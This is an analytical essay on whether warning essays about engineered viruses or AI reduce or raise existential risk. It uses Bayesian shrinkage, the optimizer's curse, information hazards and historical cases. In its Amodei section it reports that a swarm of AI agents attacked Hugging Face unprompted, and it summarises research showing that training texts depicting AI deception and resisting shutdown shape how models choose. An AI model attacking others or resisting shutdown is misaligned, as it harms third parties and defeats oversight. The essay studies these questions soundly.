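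An argument can also fail because its theory or model is wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but they left out the reactions of one kind of lithium, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

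The paper's best test case is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven. Some physicists had wondered whether the collider could create "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. The analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the upper bound it reported.

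The analysis also contained an error. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so that planet's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, 10⁻¹² per year, though it depends on a complicated model of how planets form.

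The same reasoning applies to the essay, with one important difference. A probability of catastrophe can't fall below zero, so when a report gives an extremely low figure, almost any mistake in it means that the true risk is higher. The risk reduction d has no such floor. Suppose the author's model gives a d of 10⁻⁹, and she thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being badly wrong. Then

expected d = 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × (average d if the model is wrong)

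The total is negative if that average is below −9 × 10⁻⁹. A model that counts the officials who might read the essay but omits the one reader who might misuse it could easily be wrong by that much, and it could just as easily be wrong in the other direction. Model error therefore means that the author's figure leaves out most of what determines d, but unlike in the collider case, it gives her no reason to raise or lower the figure.

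Ord and colleagues discuss a similar case, the trivial act of dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that this will destroy the world, but it has no plausible way of doing so, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. The possible effects of an essay about engineered viruses are harder to dismiss, because it is easy to describe how the essay could help or do harm.

A second, independent argument makes it less likely that a flaw will go unnoticed. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, each meant to hold even if the previous one failed. The author could also estimate d in several ways, for example from the effect of op-eds on the public and from the chance of reaching one important official. But if both estimates rest on the assumption that a new safety law would lower the risk, their agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

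### Combining a rough estimate with a prior

Even an unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low, should not always be taken at face value. How much to trust it depends on what the author believed before making it.

Suppose that she thinks of d for essays like hers as following a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation t. This is her prior. Most such essays then change the risk by less than t or not much more, and help as often as they harm. She now makes an estimate x, which equals the true d plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. By Bayes's rule, the probability density she should give to each possible d after seeing x is proportional to

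exp(−d² / 2t²) × exp(−(x − d)² / 2s²)

Collecting the terms in d turns this into another normal curve, with

mean = x t² / (t² + s²)

standard deviation = t s / √(t² + s²)

The mean is the estimate multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate towards the prior mean. The chance that the essay lowers the risk depends on how many standard deviations the new mean is above zero:

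P(d > 0) = Φ( x t / (s √(t² + s²)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

Suppose t is 10⁻⁹ and the author's model gives an estimate x of 10⁻⁷, with an error s of the same size. Multiplying x by t²/(t² + s²), which is about 1 in 10,000, gives a mean of 10⁻¹¹. That is 0.08 of a life saved in expectation, compared with 800 if the estimate is taken literally. The chance that the essay lowers the risk is Φ(0.01), or 50.4 per cent. The standard deviation stays close to 10⁻⁹, so she has learned almost nothing about d from the model.

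The running example used an invented credence of 50.5 per cent to get the same 0.08 of a life. Here a credence very close to that follows from assumptions about t, x and s. The author needs to defend those assumptions, but she doesn't need to tell 50.4 from 50 per cent by introspection.

She could be much more confident with a better estimate. If x were 10⁻⁹, she would need an error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to be 95 per cent sure that the essay helps. The imaginary experiment would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ worlds in each arm to achieve that. She could also average rough estimates, since independent errors partly cancel, but if each had an error of 10⁻⁷, she would need about 35,000 of them.

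### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the same formula in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) to criticise a way of choosing between charities. People multiplied several rough guesses to estimate how much good a donation would do, then treated the product as the donation's expected value. Some of them argued that charities working against human extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

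Karnofsky first objected on intuitive grounds to ranking acts by raw estimates of their value. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If he ranked the acts by these estimates, he would let the child drown. Ranking this way also gives charities a reason to be vague, because a donor who ignores the quality of an estimate can't reward a charity for providing a better one.

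The formal objection begins by comparing two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. Karnofsky points to BeerAdvocate, a review site that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. The average of all beers is the prior, and the more real reviews a beer has, the further its score can move from that average.

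Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the normal model and lets the error vary. He applies it to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get them. Measure value in units of the prior's standard deviation, so that t is 1, and let the stranger's claim imply a value of X for paying him. Karnofsky supposes that the estimate is so rough that the right value could easily be 0 or 2X, and sets its error at X. Putting x = s = X into the formula gives

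adjusted value = X / (X² + 1)

Once X is above 1, this value falls as X rises. The size of the claim grows in proportion to X, but the weight it should get shrinks in proportion to 1/X², so a claim ten times as large has about a tenth of the value.

This result depends on how quickly the error grows. If the error stays fixed while the claim grows, the adjusted value rises in proportion to the claim. If the error grows with the square root of the claim, the adjusted value levels off instead of falling. The table compares these cases with the common method of multiplying a doubtful claim by a small probability that it is right.

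| Claimed value X | Error equal to X | Error equal to √X | Error fixed at 10 | 0.01% chance that the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.0 | 9,901 | 100 |

Karnofsky's assumption that the error grows with the claim is reasonable when both come from multiplying guesses. If the author doubles her guess at how many officials will read the essay, she doubles both her estimate of d and its possible error. The assumption would be less reasonable if better data led her to a higher estimate.

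He uses the last column to criticise ad hoc discounts. Someone who assumes that a claim is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless may feel very cautious, but their estimate still grows without limit as the claimed effect grows. The right discount depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from what experience suggests. The same criticism applies to an author who might take 99 per cent off her essay's effect because other people would have made the same points. That discount doesn't account for possible errors in the rest of the calculation.

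Toby Ord, commenting on the post, accepted that estimates need adjusting but objected to the normal curve. A normal prior treats very large effects as almost impossible, giving a probability below 10⁻²³ to values at least 10 standard deviations above the mean. Ord thought this was the wrong distribution for cases like Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky replied that a normal or log-normal prior was more reasonable there than Ord believed, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it. However, the falling values in the first column do depend on it, since a prior that gave extreme effects more probability would shrink extreme claims less.

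Ord also thought the post conflated the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value with the method of calculating that value. He believed Karnofsky had shown only that some people calculate it badly. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post, replied that the practical problem was more serious than this suggests. He argued that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs is usually a poor way to pursue it, much as nobody explains the Second World War by simulating elementary particles.

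Another commenter, Jonah S., defended explicit numbers, arguing that the value of projects may vary by many orders of magnitude and that intuition often misses such differences. The later survey of extinction estimates gives him some support, since people whose answers fall by a factor of 750,000 when the question changes are unlikely to have a reliable sense of the difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹¹. But the same finding makes it hard to choose a prior by intuition, which is what Karnofsky recommends when no formula is good enough.

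### Choosing the estimate that looks best

An author who publishes the most promising of several drafts will also usually overestimate its value, even if the estimate for each draft is unbiased. This is because choosing the highest estimate favours drafts that were overestimated by chance as well as drafts that are better. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse, and Luke Muehlhauser explains it for a general audience in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

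The clearest case is when all the options are worth the same. Suppose ten drafts would each have no effect on the risk, and the author estimates each effect with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1,200 lives saved. With a hundred drafts, it will be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The true gain is zero in both cases, so the highest estimate tends to overstate it even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

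Avoiding explicit numbers doesn't prevent the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) describes a donor who informally compares how he feels about several funding opportunities, and points out that this also involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation. The author may have done something similar without noticing, if she considered a dozen subjects and chose engineered viruses because an essay about them seemed most likely to matter.

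Shrinkage corrects for the curse if the prior is right. When every draft has the same prior and the same error, it shrinks all the estimates by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The order can change when some estimates are more precise than others. Suppose one draft has an estimate of 10⁻⁷ with an error of 10⁻⁷, and another has an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ with an error of 10⁻⁹. With t at 10⁻⁹, the first estimate shrinks to 10⁻¹¹ and the second to 10⁻⁹, so the second draft now ranks higher.

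### Significant results with the wrong sign

Selection can also mislead about the direction of an effect. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin studied what happens when researchers look for a small effect with a noisy method and pay attention only to statistically significant results. Suppose the true effect is positive and a tenth of the standard error. A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. The chance of a significant positive result is Φ(−1.86), or 3.1 per cent, and the chance of a significant negative one is Φ(−2.06), or 2.0 per cent. So

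0.0197 / (0.0197 + 0.0314) ≈ 0.39

About 39 per cent of the significant results have the wrong sign. The rest have the right sign, but each is at least 19 times as large as the true effect.

With a true effect of 10⁻⁹ and a standard error of 10⁻⁷, the proportion of significant results with the wrong sign rises to 49 per cent. An author who used such a method and published only significant results would get the direction of the effect right only slightly more often than by guessing.

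This problem doesn't affect the experiments on op-eds. If the six groups in Coppock and colleagues' public sample were about equal in size, the average effect on opinion was roughly nine times its standard error, so it almost certainly has the sign they reported. Researchers can establish which way an essay shifts its readers' opinions, but the noise enters between that shift and any effect on the risk of catastrophe.

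### What the prior decides

Shrinkage makes the expected d small but not zero. In the example it left 10⁻¹¹, which multiplied by 8 billion lives gives 0.08 of a life. The product can be large again if someone puts the value at stake far above 8 billion lives. The low figure also depends on the width and centre chosen for the prior.

David Barry, another commenter on the GiveWell post, showed how much the width can matter. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for a charity that treats schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed it described the top 5 per cent of such charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent differ by a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. So two people who agree on the published estimate could still disagree by a factor of 17 about what to expect from a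 charity they haven't examined.

The author's prior may also be too narrow, because a few essays matter far more than the rest. Suppose that the effects of 999 essays in 1,000 are drawn from the prior used so far, with t at 10⁻⁹, and the effect of the remaining one is drawn from a much wider prior, with t at 10⁻⁷. The same estimate of 10⁻⁷, with the same error, then gives an expected d of about 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹. More than four fifths of that comes from the small chance that her essay's effect was drawn from the wider prior. Ord's objection to normal priors is therefore relevant even to modest claims.

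The position of the centre matters more, because it can change the sign. If the prior has mean m instead of zero, the adjusted mean becomes

(m s² + x t²) / (t² + s²)

With the numbers used before, this is 0.9999m + 0.0001x. If m is −2 × 10⁻¹¹ instead of zero, a shift of a fiftieth of the prior's standard deviation, the expected gain of 10⁻¹¹ becomes a loss of the same size. If m is 10⁻⁹, which the logarithmic model of AI safety careers suggested for one text, the expected gain is about 8 lives and the essay has an 84 per cent chance of helping. The estimate x is the same in all three cases and has almost no influence on the result.

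Centring the prior on zero is natural for someone who has no idea whether essays like hers do good or harm, but it assumes that their benefits and harms are equal on average. Karnofsky found it hard to say whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. Similarly, the author has to decide whether to compare her essay with warnings about pandemics, popular writing on biology or everything anyone publishes, and nobody knows the average effect of any of these on existential risk.

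Using a single curve for both size and direction may also be a mistake. An estimate made by multiplying the number of readers, the share who change their minds and the effect of a law can be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still have the right sign. For such products Karnofsky allows a log-normal model, which applies the formula to the logarithm of the effect. Ord pointed out that this fails at the lower end, because some projects do net harm and a log-normal quantity can never be negative. A log-normal curve could therefore describe only the size of d in the essay.

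Suppose the author's prior for that size has its median at 10⁻⁹ and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, while her estimate is 10⁻⁷ with an error of two orders of magnitude. The combined median is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 40 times smaller than her estimate. The earlier calculation reduced the same estimate by a factor of 10,000, largely because its curve treated a rough estimate of size as equally rough evidence about direction. If she treats size and direction separately, she still has to supply q, the probability that the essay lowers the risk. If q is 0.505 whatever the size, the expected d is only a hundredth of the expected size. To estimate q better, she needs to know what people would do after reading the essay, because a better estimate of how many will read it would not change q.

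## Reasons to expect benefit and reasons to expect harm

The author's credence q depends on who reads the essay and what they do next. A health minister who reads about engineered viruses might require DNA suppliers to check their customers, but a terrorist who reads the same essay might look for a supplier that doesn't. The author can list ways the essay could help or harm, and ask what would have to be true for each to matter and whether anything like it has happened before.

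### How a warning could help

An essay can help by alerting someone who could reduce the danger but underrates it. It helps only if that reader would not soon have learned the same thing elsewhere, believes what she reads, and then does something that works. The op-ed experiments provide evidence only that readers believe what they read. For a danger that newspapers discuss every month, the first of these conditions may be the hardest to meet.

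An essay can also lead to research. Researchers seldom record which text prompted their work, but in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) credit essays by four writers, including Alex Turner and Joe Carlsmith, with much of their initial interest in how writing about AI affects the behaviour of AI systems. They state that their paper would not exist without those essays. Such research lowers the risk only if it helps people who want to prevent a catastrophe more than people who might cause one. Work on how a virus spreads, for example, could improve vaccines or weapons.

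Finally, an essay can build political support. A few articles in small outlets can set off thousands of posts on a subject, but this lowers the risk only if lack of attention is what is holding up a good law. If officials already want to act but have no workable plan, more public alarm may quickly produce a bad law.

### How a warning could do harm

Nick Bostrom named one kind of harm an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his categories, lists several that apply to the essay. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas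 or data that are already known.

The author can leave out genetic sequences, but the other two hazards are harder to avoid because a warning has to state the idea and draw attention to it. The attention does harm if the warning reaches someone who has the means and motive for an attack but had not thought of this one or had not taken it seriously.

Public warnings about a weapon have drawn terrorists' interest to it at least once. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer in Kabul and published it in *The Atlantic* in 2004. The memo doesn't show that the warnings raised the risk overall, since al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack and the same warnings may have led governments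 to prepare.

A warning that a technology could overturn the world can also attract investors and rivals, because readers may infer that whoever controls the technology will be powerful. The warning raises the risk if enough readers believe this but discount the danger, or decide that the danger is a reason to develop the technology before others do.

An essay that recommends a remedy may falsely reassure readers that the problem is under control. If they then drop precautions that worked better than the remedy, the risk rises. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so an author who checks her draft only for information hazards could miss this effect.

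Lastly, an exaggerated or premature warning may discredit later ones. This matters only if the audience remembers the failed warning and trusts a better one less because of it. Direct evidence is hard to get because we would need to know how people would have reacted to the later warning if the earlier one had never appeared.

### Three works with disputed effects

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the area around Kansas City. About 100 million people watched it. President Reagan had seen it in advance, and wrote in his diary on 10 October that it left him greatly depressed and that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". That sentence could support both the view that more missiles make war less likely and the view that negotiation does.

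Later events don't settle the question. Three days after the broadcast, new American missiles reached West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing missiles of that class. NATO had planned the deployment since 1979, so the film did not cause it. The treaty also had other causes, including Gorbachev's rise to power and Reagan's long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates Reagan's turn towards conciliation to January 1984 and counts the film among its causes, along with a briefing on American war plans and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow. Her account makes a beneficial effect plausible, but several causes occurred within a few months, so nobody can isolate the film's effect.

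Some readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity, responded by funding safety research and by founding an AI company. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on AI safety. Sam Altman also praised the book on his blog in 2015, and that December he and Musk founded OpenAI with others. OpenAI became one of the leading developers of AI.

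Critics argue that writing of this kind helped start the race it warned against. The most direct testimony is a February 2023 tweet by Altman about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for years before Bostrom's book. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of general AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

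Altman took part in that decision, so his statement is some evidence. But he was writing about a prominent critic of his company, and it suited him to claim that the critic had helped to create it. His statement also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Google had bought DeepMind before *Superintelligence* appeared, so large companies were already investing in the field. But the book also helped to make AI safety a subject that donors would fund. Its net effect depends on how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of it and how much better people will understand them by then, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

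A recent case shows that much can be visible within weeks while the effect on risk stays unknown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of these companies, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments.

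According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's three-word reply endorsed the whole plan.

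Other responses followed in November, when Amodei published a second part. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, and that six researchers from the evaluation organisation METR had had employee-like access since October. It also notes that Anthropic and its rivals kept announcing more powerful models after the first essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes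 the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

Commentators have argued for several of the routes to harm. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and stresses that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers who take the warning for marketing may discount the next one too. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while building the most powerful systems also leads others to race. That criticism is more about the company's conduct than the essay, but a persuasive essay could make the conduct look acceptable.

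A six-week delay is a real change, and the person responsible linked it to his argument. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry, so Anthropic might have delayed anyway. Whether the delay lowers existential risk depends on what Anthropic does with the time and whether a less careful company catches up.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue more generally in *AI Safety* that even successful safety work can do harm. They give the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Falling now would break a few bones, but falling from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

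The three philosophers argue that AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
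4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present as a puzzle an apparently sound argument for the implausible conclusion that we shouldn't make AI safer. They ask defenders of safety work to say which premise they reject.

Much depends on the first premise. Suppose the first failure would do harm H without safety measures and kH with them, where k is greater than 1. If the measures also have a probability r of preventing failure for good, the expected harm with them is (1 − r)kH. This is less than H when

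r > 1 − 1/k

To reduce expected harm, the measures need more than a 50 per cent chance of preventing failure altogether if the delay doubles the harm, and more than a 90 per cent chance if it multiplies the harm by ten.

Optimists think that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Even if AI helped to make itself safer, its power to protect and its power to harm would fluctuate, and one bad period would be enough for catastrophe. These are reasons to expect r to be low, but they don't show that failure is certain. The argument also weakens if harm has a maximum, because, as Cappelen and colleagues concede, it then applies only up to the level of AI power at which a failure might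 be fatal.

Another reply is that we could soften the fall, which would undermine the second premise. They accept ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but argue that mitigation can increase harm by making the time of failure less predictable. If harm grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. A failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 does (25 + 225)/2 = 125 units on average, although the average date is the same. They also admit that the argument doesn't apply to some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

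The strongest reply seems to be that later failures matter as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, because total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, even though the first attack then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but answer that AI disasters may not be independent, as these attacks are. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and AI that seems safe might attract funding and bring the final disaster forward.

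That answer is reasonable, but it means that the four premises are no longer enough to show whether safety work does harm. That also depends on how much people learn from small disasters and how much money apparent safety attracts. There is a little evidence that people do learn from small disasters. Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody was hurt, as one of the two things that convinced him to slow down, so preventing every minor failure could remove some useful warnings.

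The argument counts against texts that recommend safeguards for a technology that will keep growing more powerful, but not against texts that persuade people to stop building it. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research as a possible implication. The essay on viruses is also mostly outside the argument's scope, because checking the customers of DNA suppliers doesn't make viruses more powerful. It resembles one of the exceptions Cappelen and colleagues give, sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make scalpels more dangerous.

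### Warnings as training data

Texts about AI can affect the risk in a way that texts about viruses can't, because companies train language models on writing from the internet. If a model learns from that writing that AI systems deceive people and resist shutdown, it may do the same, so the warnings could help cause the behaviour they describe.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The first learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary data. The second learned from the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third learned from the ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems do harmful things. The fourth learned from the ordinary data plus as many invented documents in which AI systems behave well.

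The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. They had generated training documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to them.

| Training data | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, held-back questions |
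|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the harmful ones had a small effect that did not. The drop from 45 to 31 per cent after filtering suggests that existing writing about AI makes models somewhat worse, but the filter also removed fiction, news and technical writing, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of warnings.

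Before releasing a model, companies train it further to make it helpful and safe. After a simple version of that training, the model trained on harmful examples made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the harmful examples only near the end of the original training, the increase in harmful choices persisted. The benefit of good examples also persisted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made harmful choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one.

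The experiment varied millions of documents at once, so it can't show what one text does. Dividing the six-point increase among the roughly 7.4 million harmful documents gives each an average effect of about 8 × 10⁻⁹ on the probability of a harmful choice. The same division gives zero for the held-back questions and a negative number for the same model after further training, so the experiment doesn't establish even the sign of the effect. Its results are also multiple-choice answers from small models, with one training run for each condition, which are only indirect evidence about existential risk.

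Many of the good documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful act and rejects it, so writing about danger need not resemble the harmful examples. These results give an author who worries about this route some reason to think that including such cases would help.

### Whether survival is good overall

Even if an author knew that her essay lowers the risk of extinction, she would know only the sign of d and would still have to determine the sign of V, the value at stake.

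*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025), a preprint on ignorance about the value of the long-term future, begins with the case for optimism. People live longer than they used to, far fewer children die of infectious diseases, and, according to the philosopher Peter Singer, moral concern has widened from the tribe to all of humanity. If these trends continue, the future should be very good. A further argument is that survivors can keep studying whether the future is likely to be good and change course, whereas extinction is irreversible. This argument is weaker if the survivors live under a permanent dictatorship that doesn't care about the answer.

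Kruus doubts that anyone can extend the trends far enough. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within about five years. Even population forecasts rarely go much beyond a century, while estimates of the future's value assume good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Kruus also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends on what people will discover, and that nobody can predict a discovery without already having made it. This rules out detailed forecasts, though perhaps not the modest prediction that people will go on trying to avoid pain.

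One objection is that few human lives are worse than never having lived, perhaps for biological reasons that will persist. Kruus replies that this may not hold for digital minds or for animals, which could greatly outnumber people. Many specialists think wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. Natural selection can also favour unpleasant experiences, such as fear, when they help an animal survive. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, a forum post, also asks when, if ever, humanity will stop farming animals that have miserable lives. It concludes that any verdict on survival rests on judgement calls that the evidence neither clearly supports nor undermines.

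Suppose this ignorance is complete and justifies treating very good and very bad futures as equally likely. The long-term future then has an expected value of zero, and the calculation includes only people now alive. Kruus applies this to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefit of spending $250 billion on health systems to cut biological existential risk by 1 per cent. The life-years at stake fall from 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹¹, so each one saved costs 25,000 times as much. The programme originally did better than GiveWell's top charities on five of six estimates, but after this change it does better on one.

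Slight optimism about the future restores most of the result. On Kruus's model, the programme does better on four of the six estimates if there is a 50.1 per cent chance that the future it saves is good on balance. Kruus concludes that the case for reducing the risk is quite robust. But someone would have to distinguish a 50.1 per cent chance from a 50 per cent chance when thinking about the next hundred million years, which is harder than telling whether an essay is slightly more likely to help than to harm.

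The two doubts combine by multiplication. Let s be the author's credence that survival is good in the long run, and suppose for simplicity that the long-term future is worth either W or −W. If the essay changes the risk by an amount a in one direction or the other, and the two questions are independent, then

expected long-run value = a(2q − 1) × W(2s − 1)

The essay does good in the long run if both signs are positive or both are negative, so

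P(good) = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

When q is 0.505 and s is 0.501, this probability is 50.001 per cent. If she were 90 per cent sure of each sign, it would be 82 per cent. If s is exactly 0.5, it is 50 per cent no matter how much she learns about her readers. If s is below 0.5, evidence that the essay lowers the risk is a reason not to publish, considering only the long-term future.

The deaths of the 8 billion people now alive would be bad on almost any view, so these people add a separate term to the expected value, and its sign depends only on q. An author who can predict nothing about the long-term future can still have a reason to prevent a catastrophe. She may also be able to affect which future the survivors get. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against treating the reduction of existential risk as the only priority, because many projects could greatly change the long-term future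 in other ways. On that view, an essay on how to respond to a plague without permanent emergency powers might do more good by improving the surviving world than by making survival more likely.

### Evidence about one text

The author can learn more about q than about s, but only from evidence that would be more likely if the essay lowers the risk than if it raises it. By Bayes's rule, evidence three times as likely in the first case would raise q from 0.505 to about 0.75. With an effect of 10⁻⁹ either way, the expected number of lives saved would rise from 0.08 to about 4, a larger gain than she could get from a tenfold increase in readers.

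Readership, citations and praise mostly don't indicate whether a work helps or harms. For example, a film that reduces the chance of war is about as likely to reach an audience of 100 million as one that hardens both sides.

Better evidence would be a reply from a DNA supplier that had read a draft and changed its screening because of it. The author would need to ask whether the company had already planned the change. Before publishing, she could also give the draft to someone who knows how attackers work and ask what attackers could learn from it that they couldn't easily find elsewhere. If there is nothing, the remaining danger is mostly that the essay draws attention to the subject, and she can compare the few people it might tempt with the officials it might alert.

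For some texts, it is clear without such inquiries whether to expect benefit or harm. A private letter telling a supplier about a gap in its screening reaches the people who can close the gap and almost nobody who would exploit it. Posting the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, with instructions for making it, helps attackers far more than it helps specialists who already have the sequence. The author's general essay falls between the two, but she can make it more like the letter by leaving out the methods of attack, asking for one specific precaution, and sending the essay first to the people who could take that precaution.

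## Whether unknown effects cancel out

Nobody can tell the author what her essay will have changed in 200 years, even if a DNA supplier who has read a draft can tell her what he will change because of it. James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, based an objection to consequentialism on this kind of ignorance. The consequences of an act go on indefinitely, and people can foresee only a tiny part of them. A doctor who saved a pregnant woman many centuries ago may have saved an ancestor of Hitler. If consequentialism is true, he argued, people have almost no idea which acts are right, and the theory can't guide anyone.

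Greaves points out that the objection is a problem for more than consequentialism, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. In her reconstruction, the objection relies on the claim that an act's unforeseeable effects might reverse a verdict based on its foreseeable ones. We could dismiss this worry if remote effects were always small, or if they cancelled out.

### Why remote effects are large

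The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought the remote effects of an act were small, like the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, and G. E. Moore had suggested something similar in 1903. Greaves replies that even trivial acts change who is conceived. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time, and so delay or hurry other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything this child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of her stopping. The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation.

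The essay will have effects like these too, if only because someone stays up ten minutes later to finish it.

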